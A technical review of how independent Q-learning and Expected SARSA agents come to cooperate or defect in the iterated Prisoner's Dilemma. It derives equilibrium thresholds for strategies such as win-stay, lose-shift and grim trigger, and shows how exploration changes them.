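# How independent temporal-difference learners come to cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

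## The game, the learning rule and what counts as cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so each player's choice can affect what the other does later. Political scientists and evolutionary biologists have long used the game as a minimal model of the conflict between private advantage and common benefit.

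Temporal-difference learning is a family of trial-and-error methods in which a program estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run and corrects an estimate slightly after each step. The program starts with no strategy and no description of the game. When two such programs play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depends heavily on the settings. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) ran 1,000 pairs of learners that acted at random in one round out of a hundred, and by the end the pairs almost always cooperated. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained similar learners that acted at random half the time, and these learned to defect in every situation. The two experiments also differed in payoffs, learning rate and discounting, so the rate of random actions is only one possible cause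 of the different results.

### One round and many rounds

Four payoffs define the game. The worked examples in this section use the values below, which are the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields T instead of R. If the other player defects, defecting yields P instead of S. Defection is therefore better either way, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

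Many papers, including *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021), add the condition 2R > T + S. This rules out games in which two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so steady cooperation gives the pair the highest combined payoff.

Papers scale the payoffs differently. Barfuss and Meylahn fix R at 1 and P at 0 and vary T and S. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the donation game, in which a cooperator loses c and the other player gains b, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the incentives, so games on different scales can be compared. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs in the table and then halving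 them gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. The temptation in that game is larger than in the Barfuss and Meylahn experiment described above, where T was 1.5 and S was −0.2.

In the repeated game, a choice can affect rewards in later rounds. The discount factor, gamma, sets how much those later rewards count. A reward one round later is multiplied by gamma, a reward two rounds later by gamma squared, and so on, so a constant reward r in every round adds up to r/(1 − gamma). Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. With gamma at 0.9, cooperating throughout is worth 3/0.1 = 30. Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14. With gamma at 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so defecting is the better choice.

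Defection no longer dominates once the rounds are linked, although it remains the best reply to some opponents, such as a player who always defects. The folk theorem implies that players who care enough about the future can sustain mutual cooperation as a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. This depends on there being no fixed final round. If both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. One can also read gamma as the probability that the game continues for another round, which gives the same sums without assuming that anyone plays forever.

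Whether two programs that start with no knowledge of the game will find such an equilibrium depends on what they can remember and how they learn. The folk theorem does not cover this question.

### Four states and sixteen strategies

The learners here remember only the previous round, and that memory is their state. The four possible states are CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the learner's own last action and the second is the other player's. If one learner cooperated and the other defected, the cooperator is in state CD and the defector is in state DC.

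This labelling doesn't affect what two learners with separate tables learn, but it matters when comparing their strategies or giving both players the same table. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study a shared table in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, so they swap the two letters when the second player looks up its action. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a single common reading of the state in their own algorithm. They point out the drawback that two players who follow the same policy on a common reading always choose the same action, so the policy cannot respond differently to an exploiter than to a victim.

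In each of the four states, a learner holds two estimates, called Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Its behaviour depends only on which of the two is larger in each state, so its eight Q-values determine one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 deterministic strategies. Two learners together form one of 16 × 16 = 256 strategy pairs. The six strategies below come up repeatedly in the research.

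| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift, which some papers call Pavlov, repeats its last action after receiving one of the two high payoffs, T or R, and switches after receiving P or S. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action. Two learners can jointly settle on always-defect, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but not on tit-for-tat. The name "anti-grim" refers to different strategies in different papers. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, use it for the strategy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Usui and Ueda use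 it for the strategy that defects after CC and cooperates after every other outcome, which is the exact opposite of grim trigger.

The state can be defined in other ways, and *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) treats its design as critical when modelling cooperation with reinforcement learning. A learner with no memory has only two Q-values and cannot reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves. One round of memory is about the least that allows retaliation, and it keeps the number of strategies small enough to list them all.

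### How a learner chooses and how it updates

A learner picks its action by the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − epsilon it plays the greedy action, the one with the higher Q-value in the current state. With probability epsilon it picks one of the two actions at random, with equal probability. Half of these random picks are the greedy action, so the learner plays the other action with probability epsilon/2. At epsilon = 0.1, each player plays its non-greedy action in about one round in twenty, and both play their greedy actions in about 90 percent of rounds (0.95 × 0.95).

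Bertrand and colleagues instead use epsilon for the probability of choosing the lower-rated action, so their values need to be doubled to match the convention used here. Their 0.5 means completely random play, which is epsilon = 1 in this report. Barfuss and Meylahn, and Meylahn and Schäfer, use the coin-toss definition.

After each round the learner updates one of its eight Q-values, the one for the state it was in and the action it took. Write s for that state, a for the action, r for the payoff just received and s′ for the new state. Q-learning, the most common version, applies this rule:

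Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + alpha × [ r + gamma × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the two actions b available in the new state, s′. The sum r + gamma × max Q(s′, b), called the target, is a new estimate of the value of the action just taken. It combines the payoff received with the learner's existing estimate of future payoffs. The learning rate, alpha, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that each update closes.

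Expected SARSA, which Barfuss and Meylahn use, changes one term. Where Q-learning takes the value of the best next action, Expected SARSA averages over both next actions, weighted by the learner's own probabilities of playing them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + alpha × [ r + gamma × ( (1 − epsilon/2) × higher Q(s′, b) + (epsilon/2) × lower Q(s′, b) ) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning values an action as though the learner will never explore again, while Expected SARSA accounts for the learner's own future random moves. The two rules are identical when epsilon is zero. SARSA, on which Expected SARSA is based, uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next, so each random move directly affects the estimate. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues show that averaging over the possible next actions lowers the variance of the updates, to zero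 in a deterministic environment. A partner that explores makes the environment stochastic, so the zero-variance result does not apply.

An example update shows the difference. Let alpha = 0.1, gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1. Both players cooperated last round, so the state is CC, where the learner's estimates are 20 for cooperating and 16 for defecting. The learner explores by defecting, the other player cooperates, and the learner receives 5. The new state is DC, where the learner's estimates are 12 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

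- Under Q-learning the target is 5 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.6. The old estimate was 16, the gap is 1.6, and a tenth of the gap brings the estimate to 16.16.
- Under Expected SARSA the average next value is 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 12 = 13.9. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 13.9 = 17.51, and the new estimate is 16.151.

The rules differ by less than a hundredth here, and the difference grows with epsilon and with the distance between the two next values. Cooperation still has a much higher value than defection in state CC, so the strategy has not changed. But a small change in the values can cause a large change in behaviour. If the learner's estimate for cooperating had been 16.1 instead of 20, this one update would have put defection ahead, and the learner would have gone from cooperating in 95 percent of its visits to CC to only 5 percent.

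The other player updates in the same round. From its side, it cooperated in CC, received 0, and is now in CD. If it uses Q-learning and its table holds the matching numbers, 20 for cooperating after CC and 14 for the best action after CD, its target is 12.6 and its estimate for cooperating after CC falls from 20 to 19.26. The single stray defection has therefore slightly raised the defector's estimate for defecting and lowered the other player's estimate for cooperating by more.

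(Meylahn and Schäfer multiply every payoff by 1 − gamma before it enters the update. This keeps all Q-values between S and T, so that an estimate of 20 would read 2.0 in the example, and it changes nothing about which action ranks higher.)

### What "independent" means

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished joint-action learners from independent learners, a distinction the field still uses. A joint-action learner estimates a value for each combination of its own and the others' actions, and keeps a record of how the others behave. An independent learner estimates values only for its own actions, applying a single-agent method as if there were no other agents.

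The memory-one learner fits the second description, although it does observe the other player's last move, which is half of its state. It treats that move as part of its environment. It has no estimate of the other player's strategy, no access to the other player's payoffs or Q-values, and no channel for messages. Each learner also trains only on its own payoff. When Bharadwaj and colleagues instead gave each learner the average of the two payoffs, the pair learned to cooperate unconditionally. The average is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 when one player defects and 1 for mutual defection, so the dilemma disappears because cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In the self-play that Bertrand and colleagues analyse, the players share a Q-table. This preserves the dilemma, but the learners are no longer independent because each immediately acts on whatever the other learns.

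### Why the usual guarantee lapses

For a single learner in a fixed environment, the Q-values in Q-learning converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate alpha shrinks at a suitable pace. The learning rates must sum to infinity, or the estimates might stall short of the true values, and their squares must have a finite sum, or random noise would never die away. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a rate of n to the power −0.7 at the nth update of a Q-value, which satisfies both conditions.

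The condition that fails is the "fixed environment", which requires the odds of each payoff and each next state to depend only on the present state and the learner's action. The condition holds against an opponent whose table never changes. If such an opponent prefers cooperation after CC and explores at epsilon = 0.1, cooperating in that state earns the learner 3 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.85 throughout play. The learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent algorithms then suffice.

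If the opponent also learns, a few bad rounds can eventually push its estimate for defecting after CC just above its estimate for cooperating. From the next visit on, cooperating in that state earns the learner an average of 0.15. Nothing the learner can observe marks the change, since the state is still CC. The learner's estimate for cooperating there is an average over experience with the opponent's old policy, so it will take many updates to catch up, and the opponent may change again in the meantime. The learner also partly caused the change, because its own moves produced the opponent's bad rounds. Researchers call an environment whose odds shift in this way non-stationary.

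Meylahn and Schäfer describe the same difficulty from the viewpoint of an outside observer. The whole system has fixed transition probabilities if its condition includes the state and both learners' tables, which hold sixteen numbers in all. Knowing the state and the two current strategies is not enough, because the chance that a strategy changes depends on how close the underlying values are. Each learner has only the state and its own eight numbers.

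Independent learning can still work, although nothing guarantees that the players' strategies will converge or what they will converge to. Claus and Boutilier observed that independent Q-learners reached an equilibrium in simple games where both players receive the same payoff, and argued that the method can work if each player's strategy eventually settles. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report that independent learners can fail to converge in theory but often do tolerably well in practice. Usui and Ueda avoid the problem by having the players take turns learning while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. This makes exact calculation possible, but the process differs from one in which two programs update after every round.

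Many of the experiments break a second condition of the guarantee by holding alpha constant. Even a lone learner's estimates would then keep fluctuating around the true values. Researchers accept this because the other learner's behaviour keeps changing, and a learner whose alpha has shrunk to zero can no longer respond.

### Three ways to count cooperation

Studies report "how much" two learners cooperate in at least three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

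The first measure of cooperation is the share of runs that end in a cooperative strategy pair. A researcher starts many pairs of learners from different Q-values, stops them all at the same point, and reads their strategies from the Q-tables. Barfuss and Meylahn do this with 1,000 runs and count how many are in always-defect, in grim trigger and in win-stay, lose-shift. The second measure is the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, which Barfuss and Meylahn also plot, over a moving window of 1,000 rounds. The third is the share of time that learners spend in cooperative strategy pairs over one long run. Meylahn and Schäfer prefer this measure because, they argue, learners with constant alpha and epsilon never settle, so there is no final strategy to record.

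To calculate how far actions depart from strategies, suppose both players use the same strategy, their tables stay fixed, and each explores at epsilon = 0.1. In the long run, their rounds divide as follows.

| Strategy of both players | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% |
| Always-defect | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

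When one of two players using win-stay, lose-shift defects at random, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. Two players using grim trigger cooperate for about ten rounds on average before one of them slips. They then defect until both happen to cooperate while exploring in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds. The share of mutual cooperation under grim trigger is epsilon/4, so it falls towards zero as exploration becomes rarer. For this reason, Meylahn and Schäfer count grim trigger as uncooperative, even though its players would cooperate indefinitely if neither slipped. A study that counted it as cooperative would report a very different total from the same runs.

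The share of runs that end in a cooperative strategy is therefore higher than the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. For example, if 80 of 100 runs end in win-stay, lose-shift and the other 20 in always-defect, both players cooperate in about 65 percent of rounds at epsilon = 0.1.

The share of runs in a given strategy pair can also differ from the share of time a single run spends in that pair. If learners keep moving between pairs until their starting Q-values no longer matter, the two shares should match once the runs are long enough. If learners get stuck, the share of runs in each pair mostly reflects the starting values. Meylahn and Schäfer check for this by starting runs from ten different sets of Q-values, and find that at some settings the time shares still differ after 200 million rounds.

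Rounds in which only one player defects count as failures if cooperation means mutual cooperation, but as successes if it means anything except mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer find that the two players split the roles of exploiter and victim about equally, and that on their payoffs such alternation earns each more than mutual defection would. They therefore report results under several definitions, including one that compares the rate of mutual cooperation with the rate that win-stay, lose-shift would produce at the same epsilon. Under that definition, a pair at epsilon = 0.1 needs mutual cooperation in about 41 percent of rounds to count as cooperative, which is half the win-stay, lose-shift rate of 81.7 percent.

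## Equilibrium calculations: the strategies two learners can settle on

Usui and Ueda assume that two players take turns learning. This process can stop only at a learning equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other. Learners that update at the same time can also stop only at such a pair, because at any other pair the expected updates push at least one learner's table towards a different strategy.

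### Testing each strategy against itself

Usui and Ueda looked for equilibria in which both players use the same deterministic strategy. Their tool is the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the payoff it brings now plus gamma times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = r + gamma × max Q(s′, b)

The right-hand side is the Q-learning target. When the equation holds for all eight Q-values, an update leaves them unchanged. Without exploration, the opponent's strategy determines r and s′ for every state and action, so there are eight equations in eight unknowns.

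The test starts by assuming that both players use the same strategy, such as always-cooperate. The next step is to solve the equations against that opponent and check whether the actions the strategy prescribes have the highest values. Against always-cooperate, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − gamma). Defecting once and then cooperating is worth T + gamma × R/(1 − gamma), which is higher because T is greater than R, so always-cooperate is not an equilibrium.

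Usui and Ueda applied this test to each of the sixteen strategies. A shortcut rules out half of them at once. The payoff and the next state depend only on the players' current actions, so the previous round matters to a learner only because it determines what the opponent will do next. If the opponent is about to cooperate in two different states, the learner faces the same choice in both and has the same best reply. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, used the same reasoning for learners with longer memories.

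Suppose both players use a strategy that acts differently after CD and after DC. When one player is in CD, the other is in DC, so one cooperates and the other defects. This means the strategy defects against cooperation in one of these states and cooperates against defection in the other. After CC, both players make the same move, so the strategy either cooperates against cooperation or defects against defection. Either way, it plays differently against the same move in different states, which a best reply cannot do. A symmetric equilibrium strategy must therefore make the same move after CD and DC, which leaves eight candidates.

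| After CC | After CD or DC | After DD | Name | Equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | C | C | Always-cooperate | No |
| C | C | D | (no common name) | No |
| C | D | C | Win-stay, lose-shift | If gamma > (T − R)/(R − P) |
| C | D | D | Grim trigger | If gamma > (T − R)/(T − P) |
| D | C | C | Opposite of grim trigger | No |
| D | C | D | Opposite of win-stay, lose-shift | No |
| D | D | C | Lose-shift | No |
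| D | D | D | Always-defect | Yes, at any gamma |

All five failures occur because, in some state, the partner is about to cooperate and a player can defect without reducing its later payoffs. For instance, two players using lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who defects after DD collects T instead of R. The next state is then DC instead of CC, but both players defect after either state, so the rest of the game is unchanged.

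Always-defect passes for any payoffs and any discount factor. The opponent defects whatever happens, so cooperating earns S instead of P and buys nothing.

### The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in the states CC and DD, called matched here, and defects in CD and DC, called mismatched. A learner facing this opponent needs to distinguish only these two situations, so the eight equations reduce to four. V denotes the value of a matched state and W the value of a mismatched one.

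- Cooperating in a matched state earns R and leads to CC, so it is worth R + gamma × V.
- Defecting in a matched state earns T and leads to DC, so it is worth T + gamma × W.
- Cooperating in a mismatched state earns S and leads to CD, so it is worth S + gamma × W.
- Defecting in a mismatched state earns P and leads to DD, so it is worth P + gamma × V.

Assume that the learner's best reply is also win-stay, lose-shift. The value of cooperating in a matched state is then V = R + gamma × V, which gives V = R/(1 − gamma). The value of defecting in a mismatched state is W = P + gamma × V.

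The assumption holds in matched states if cooperating there beats defecting:

R + gamma × V > T + gamma × W

Rearranging gives gamma × (V − W) > T − R. Since V = R + gamma × V and W = P + gamma × V, the difference V − W is simply R − P. The condition becomes

gamma × (R − P) > T − R, or gamma > (T − R)/(R − P).

In mismatched states, defecting must yield a higher return than cooperating. This requires P − S + gamma × (R − P) to be positive, which it always is because R > P > S in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

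The inequality compares a gain now with a loss one round later. Defecting on a cooperative partner gains T − R. In the next round both players defect, so the first defector loses R − P, and after that they cooperate again. That single loss, discounted by gamma, has to outweigh the gain. Because gamma is below 1, it can do so only if R − P exceeds T − R, or equivalently if 2R > T + P.

Grim trigger punishes a defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Against it, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − gamma), and defecting once is worth T + gamma × P/(1 − gamma). Cooperating is worth more when gamma > (T − R)/(T − P). Since T is greater than R, T − P is greater than R − P, so grim trigger's threshold is always the lower of the two.

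Usui and Ueda checked these results by running Q-learning against an opponent with a fixed strategy, using payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. With these payoffs, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is gamma = 2/3. Against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, the program learned win-stay, lose-shift at gamma = 0.9 and always-defect at gamma = 0.2, as predicted. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection only mildly. At gamma = 0.9, the calculated values after CC are 40 for cooperating and 39.3 for defecting, compared with 40 and 15 against grim trigger. Meylahn and Schäfer use such gaps to derive a separate condition, for cooperation to dominate over time.

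In the first test against grim trigger, the program learned the wrong reply. Grim trigger's threshold on these payoffs is 0.4, so the best reply at gamma = 0.2 is always-defect, but the program learned grim trigger. The fixed opponent never made a mistake, so it never cooperated again after the program's first defection, and the program could try defecting after CC only once in each run. The program's estimates started at zero and alpha was 0.2, so that single update raised its estimate for defecting to 1.2, far below the correct 6.25. When Usui and Ueda had the opponent make a mistake in one round out of a hundred, play returned to CC often enough for the program to learn always-defect. To find the best reply, a learner must repeatedly visit the states where it can discover it, and when both players are learning, only exploration guarantees those visits.

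### Why tit-for-tat fails

The shortcut has already excluded tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy for this game, because tit-for-tat defects after CD and cooperates after DC. A numerical example illustrates the problem, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a gamma of 0.9, and an opponent that copies the learner's last move.

After both CC and CD, a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate next, because the learner has just cooperated. With gamma = 0.9, cooperating from then on is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in either state. Defecting and then following tit-for-tat gives payoffs that alternate between 5 and 0, which are worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. The learner should therefore cooperate in both states. Tit-for-tat cooperates after CC but retaliates after CD, which lowers the retaliating player's own return. At gamma = 0.5, defecting is better in both states, worth 6.67 compared with 6 for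 cooperating.

The one exception is an exact tie. Usui and Ueda find that tit-for-tat satisfies the equations only when T + S = R + P and gamma equals (T − R)/(R − S). The donation game always meets the payoff condition, and its tie falls at gamma = c/b. Even at the tie, the learner is indifferent between the two actions, and any small change in its estimates could make it prefer either one.

Usui and Ueda also solved for the best replies to a fixed tit-for-tat opponent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply is always-cooperate when gamma is above 2/3. If the two players then take turns learning, the tit-for-tat player switches to always-defect, the best reply to always-cooperate, and the other player then learns always-defect too. A pair that begins with one player using tit-for-tat can therefore end in permanent mutual defection, even when both players have a high gamma.

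Two patient players using tit-for-tat still form a Nash equilibrium, a standard result, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by departing from the path of play. If both start by cooperating, that path never leaves CC. A learning equilibrium requires the strategy to be a best reply in all four states, which is the appropriate standard for learners that explore, since they visit all four. Game theorists have a similar requirement, subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to remain a best reply after any history of play. Usui and Ueda point out that always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can all meet it, but tit-for-tat cannot. Bertrand and colleagues include proofs for always-defect and for win-stay, lose-shift.

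Usui and Ueda considered only pairs with matching strategies, which left open whether two different strategies could form an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn check all 256 pairs. They draw an arrow from each pair to the pair formed by each player's best reply to the other's strategy, so an equilibrium is a pair whose arrow points back to itself. Only the same three symmetric pairs are equilibria.

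### The thresholds on two sets of payoffs

Whether two learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift depends heavily on the payoffs. The table shows the results of the two formulas for the payoffs in Barfuss and Meylahn's main example and for the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from defecting once, T − R | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss from one round of punishment, R − P | 1 | 2 |
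| Threshold for grim trigger | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Threshold for win-stay, lose-shift | 1/2 | 1 |

On the familiar payoffs, the gain from defecting and the loss from one round of punishment are both 2, but the loss comes a round later and so counts for less. At gamma = 0.9, cooperating throughout against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent is worth 30, while defecting once, accepting the punishment and returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2. The advantage of defecting once shrinks as gamma approaches 1 but remains positive, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1.

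The textbook payoffs therefore rule out the forgiving cooperative equilibrium before any learning starts. Raising R from 3 to 3.5 would restore it, with a threshold of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Neither formula includes S, because without exploration a player following either strategy never cooperates with a partner that is about to defect.

### How exploration raises the thresholds

Exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate after CC in two ways. The partner may defect at random even if the learner cooperates, and may cooperate at random when it should punish the learner for defecting. The derivation for win-stay, lose-shift needs only small changes to include both effects.

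In a matched state the partner cooperates with probability 1 − epsilon/2. Defecting instead of cooperating gains T − R if the partner cooperates and P − S if it defects, for an average of

G = (1 − epsilon/2) × (T − R) + (epsilon/2) × (P − S).

Defecting makes a worse next state more likely. A learner reaches a matched state with probability 1 − epsilon/2 if it cooperates and epsilon/2 if it defects, a difference of 1 − epsilon.

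It remains to find how much more a matched state is worth than a mismatched one. Under Expected SARSA, both kinds of state have the same chance of leading to a matched state in the round after. They differ only in the payoff from the coming round, and the average difference is (1 − epsilon) × (R − P). The gap was R − P without exploration, and random moves by both players shrink it. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when the discounted cost exceeds the gain:

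gamma > G / [ (1 − epsilon)² × (R − P) ]

With R = 1 and P = 0, this is the condition Barfuss and Meylahn derived. S now matters because exploration sometimes leaves a cooperator facing a defector.

Q-learning gives slightly higher thresholds because it leaves out the learner's own future exploration. Expected SARSA includes it, counting the random defections that usually earn T in a matched state and the random cooperations that usually earn S in a mismatched state. Counting both raises the value of matched states relative to mismatched ones, so omitting them narrows the gap from (1 − epsilon) × (R − P) to (1 − epsilon/2) × (R − P) − (epsilon/2) × (T − S). This expression follows from the equations of Bertrand and colleagues, with their epsilon converted.

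The next table gives the resulting ranges of gamma for T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2.

| Epsilon | Win-stay, lose-shift (Expected SARSA) | Win-stay, lose-shift (Q-learning) | Grim trigger (Expected SARSA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | above 0.50 | above 0.50 | above 0.33 |
| 0.1 | above 0.60 | above 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.90 |
| 0.2 | above 0.73 | above 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
| 0.3 | above 0.93 | none | 0.50 to 0.89 |

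Under Expected SARSA, the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium disappears when the exploration rate, epsilon, reaches about 0.33, because the threshold passes 1. Under Q-learning, it disappears at about 0.27. The choice of update rule hardly matters at low exploration rates, but between 0.27 and 0.33 robust cooperation is possible only under Expected SARSA.

Grim trigger now has an upper limit on gamma as well as a lower one, because its punishment is no longer permanent. Two players stuck in mutual defection return to CC if both happen to cooperate in the same round. At epsilon = 0.1, a learner that deliberately cooperates after DD meets a cooperating partner one time in twenty, and the pair can then have a run of mutual cooperation. The attempt usually earns S instead of P, which is a small loss with these payoffs. If gamma is above about 0.90, the chance of restoring cooperation is worth that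 loss, so grim trigger is no longer the best reply to itself and the equilibrium fails. Above that limit, the only remaining equilibria are always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift.

These conditions help explain why the learners that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained defected in every state. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to rule out win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger is also ruled out because, with epsilon at 0.5, it would need a gamma above 1 under either update rule. Always-defect was the only equilibrium left, so the learners had no cooperative strategy to settle on, whatever their learning rate or starting values.

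### Recovering from a stray defection

Grim trigger is an equilibrium over a wide range of discount factors, including many at which win-stay, lose-shift is not. The two strategies differ only in state DD, where both players have just defected, and when the players explore, this difference determines how much they cooperate.

When two players keep their strategies and exploration rates fixed, their play forms a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. At an exploration rate of epsilon = 0.1, both players follow their strategies with probability 0.9025, exactly one does with probability 0.095, and neither does with probability 0.0025.

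| Present state | Next: CC | Next: CD or DC | Next: DD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC, either strategy | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| CD or DC, either strategy | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| DD, grim trigger | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| DD, win-stay, lose-shift | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which both players in a grim trigger pair cooperate (CC). CC follows CC with probability 0.9025 and follows any other outcome with probability 0.0025, so x = 0.9025x + 0.0025(1 − x). The solution is x = 0.025, or 2.5 percent.

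When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, their moves differ in 9.5 percent of rounds, regardless of what happened before, and match in the other 90.5 percent. Both players cooperate with probability 0.9025 after a round in which their moves matched and 0.0025 after one in which they differed. The long-run probability of mutual cooperation is therefore 0.9025 × 0.905 + 0.0025 × 0.095, or about 82 percent.

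A win-stay, lose-shift pair recovers from a slip through a single round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player who slipped receives 5, then 1, then 3, while its partner receives 0, then 1, then 3. The round of mutual defection both punishes the slip and signals both players to return to cooperation at the same time. Under grim trigger, mutual defection leads only to more defection.

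Tit-for-tat would do poorly here even if learners could settle on it. After one random defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other until another random move interrupts them. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four states, however rarely they explore.

With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and epsilon at 0.1, a player in a win-stay, lose-shift pair earns an average of 0.88 per round, while a player in a grim trigger pair earns 0.09, barely more than the 0.06 it would earn if both always defected. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore treat win-stay, lose-shift as the only one of the three equilibria that supports cooperation robustly.

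### What a second round of memory adds

A learner that remembers two rounds has sixteen states instead of four, and 65,536 deterministic strategies instead of sixteen. Ueda could not test them all. He derived a condition that any symmetric equilibrium must satisfy, which extends the requirement that players treat CD and DC alike. He then found three strategies that form equilibria. His thresholds assume no exploration.

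Two of the three are delayed versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. They apply the usual rule to the outcome of the round before last and ignore the most recent one. Any punishment arrives a round later, so gamma squared replaces gamma in the condition. The new thresholds are the square roots of the originals and are therefore stricter. With T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0, delayed win-stay, lose-shift needs a gamma above 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary version.

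The remaining strategy, All-or-None, makes cooperation easier to sustain. A player using it cooperates only if the two players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds. One defection therefore brings two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. A defector gains T − R and then loses R − P twice, so cooperating after CC is worthwhile if

(gamma + gamma²) × (R − P) > T − R.

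For All-or-None to be an equilibrium, the condition above must also hold with P − S in place of T − R, so that players are willing to carry out the punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the T − R condition is the stricter of the two, and it holds when gamma exceeds 0.62. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium with these payoffs at any discount factor. One more round of memory is thus enough to give the textbook game an equilibrium in which players cooperate and forgive.

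Longer memory does not remove the equilibria already found. If the opponent responds only to the last round, earlier rounds don't help a learner predict the opponent's next move, so the best reply still uses only the last round. Ueda proves this for memories of any finite length, so always-defect remains an equilibrium for all of them. The full list of equilibria between players who remember two rounds is unknown.

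### Several equilibria at once

An equilibrium calculation identifies the outcomes that can last once learners reach them, but when several equilibria exist, it does not predict which one they will reach. In the experiment by Barfuss and Meylahn in which nearly all of 1,000 pairs ended up cooperating, gamma was 0.98 and epsilon was 0.01. At that epsilon, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if gamma is above 0.51, and grim trigger is one if gamma is between about 0.34 and 0.99. Both were therefore equilibria in the experiment, as was always defecting, so the calculation would have been just as consistent with 1,000 pairs that always defected. Which equilibrium the learners reach depends partly on each one's basin of attraction, the set of starting values from which learning leads to it.

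Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, shows that the starting point can matter even in a game with no dilemma. In a single round of the harmony game, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. For the repeated game with R = 3, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, the same method yields three symmetric equilibria when players are sufficiently patient: always-cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift, and lose-shift, which fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

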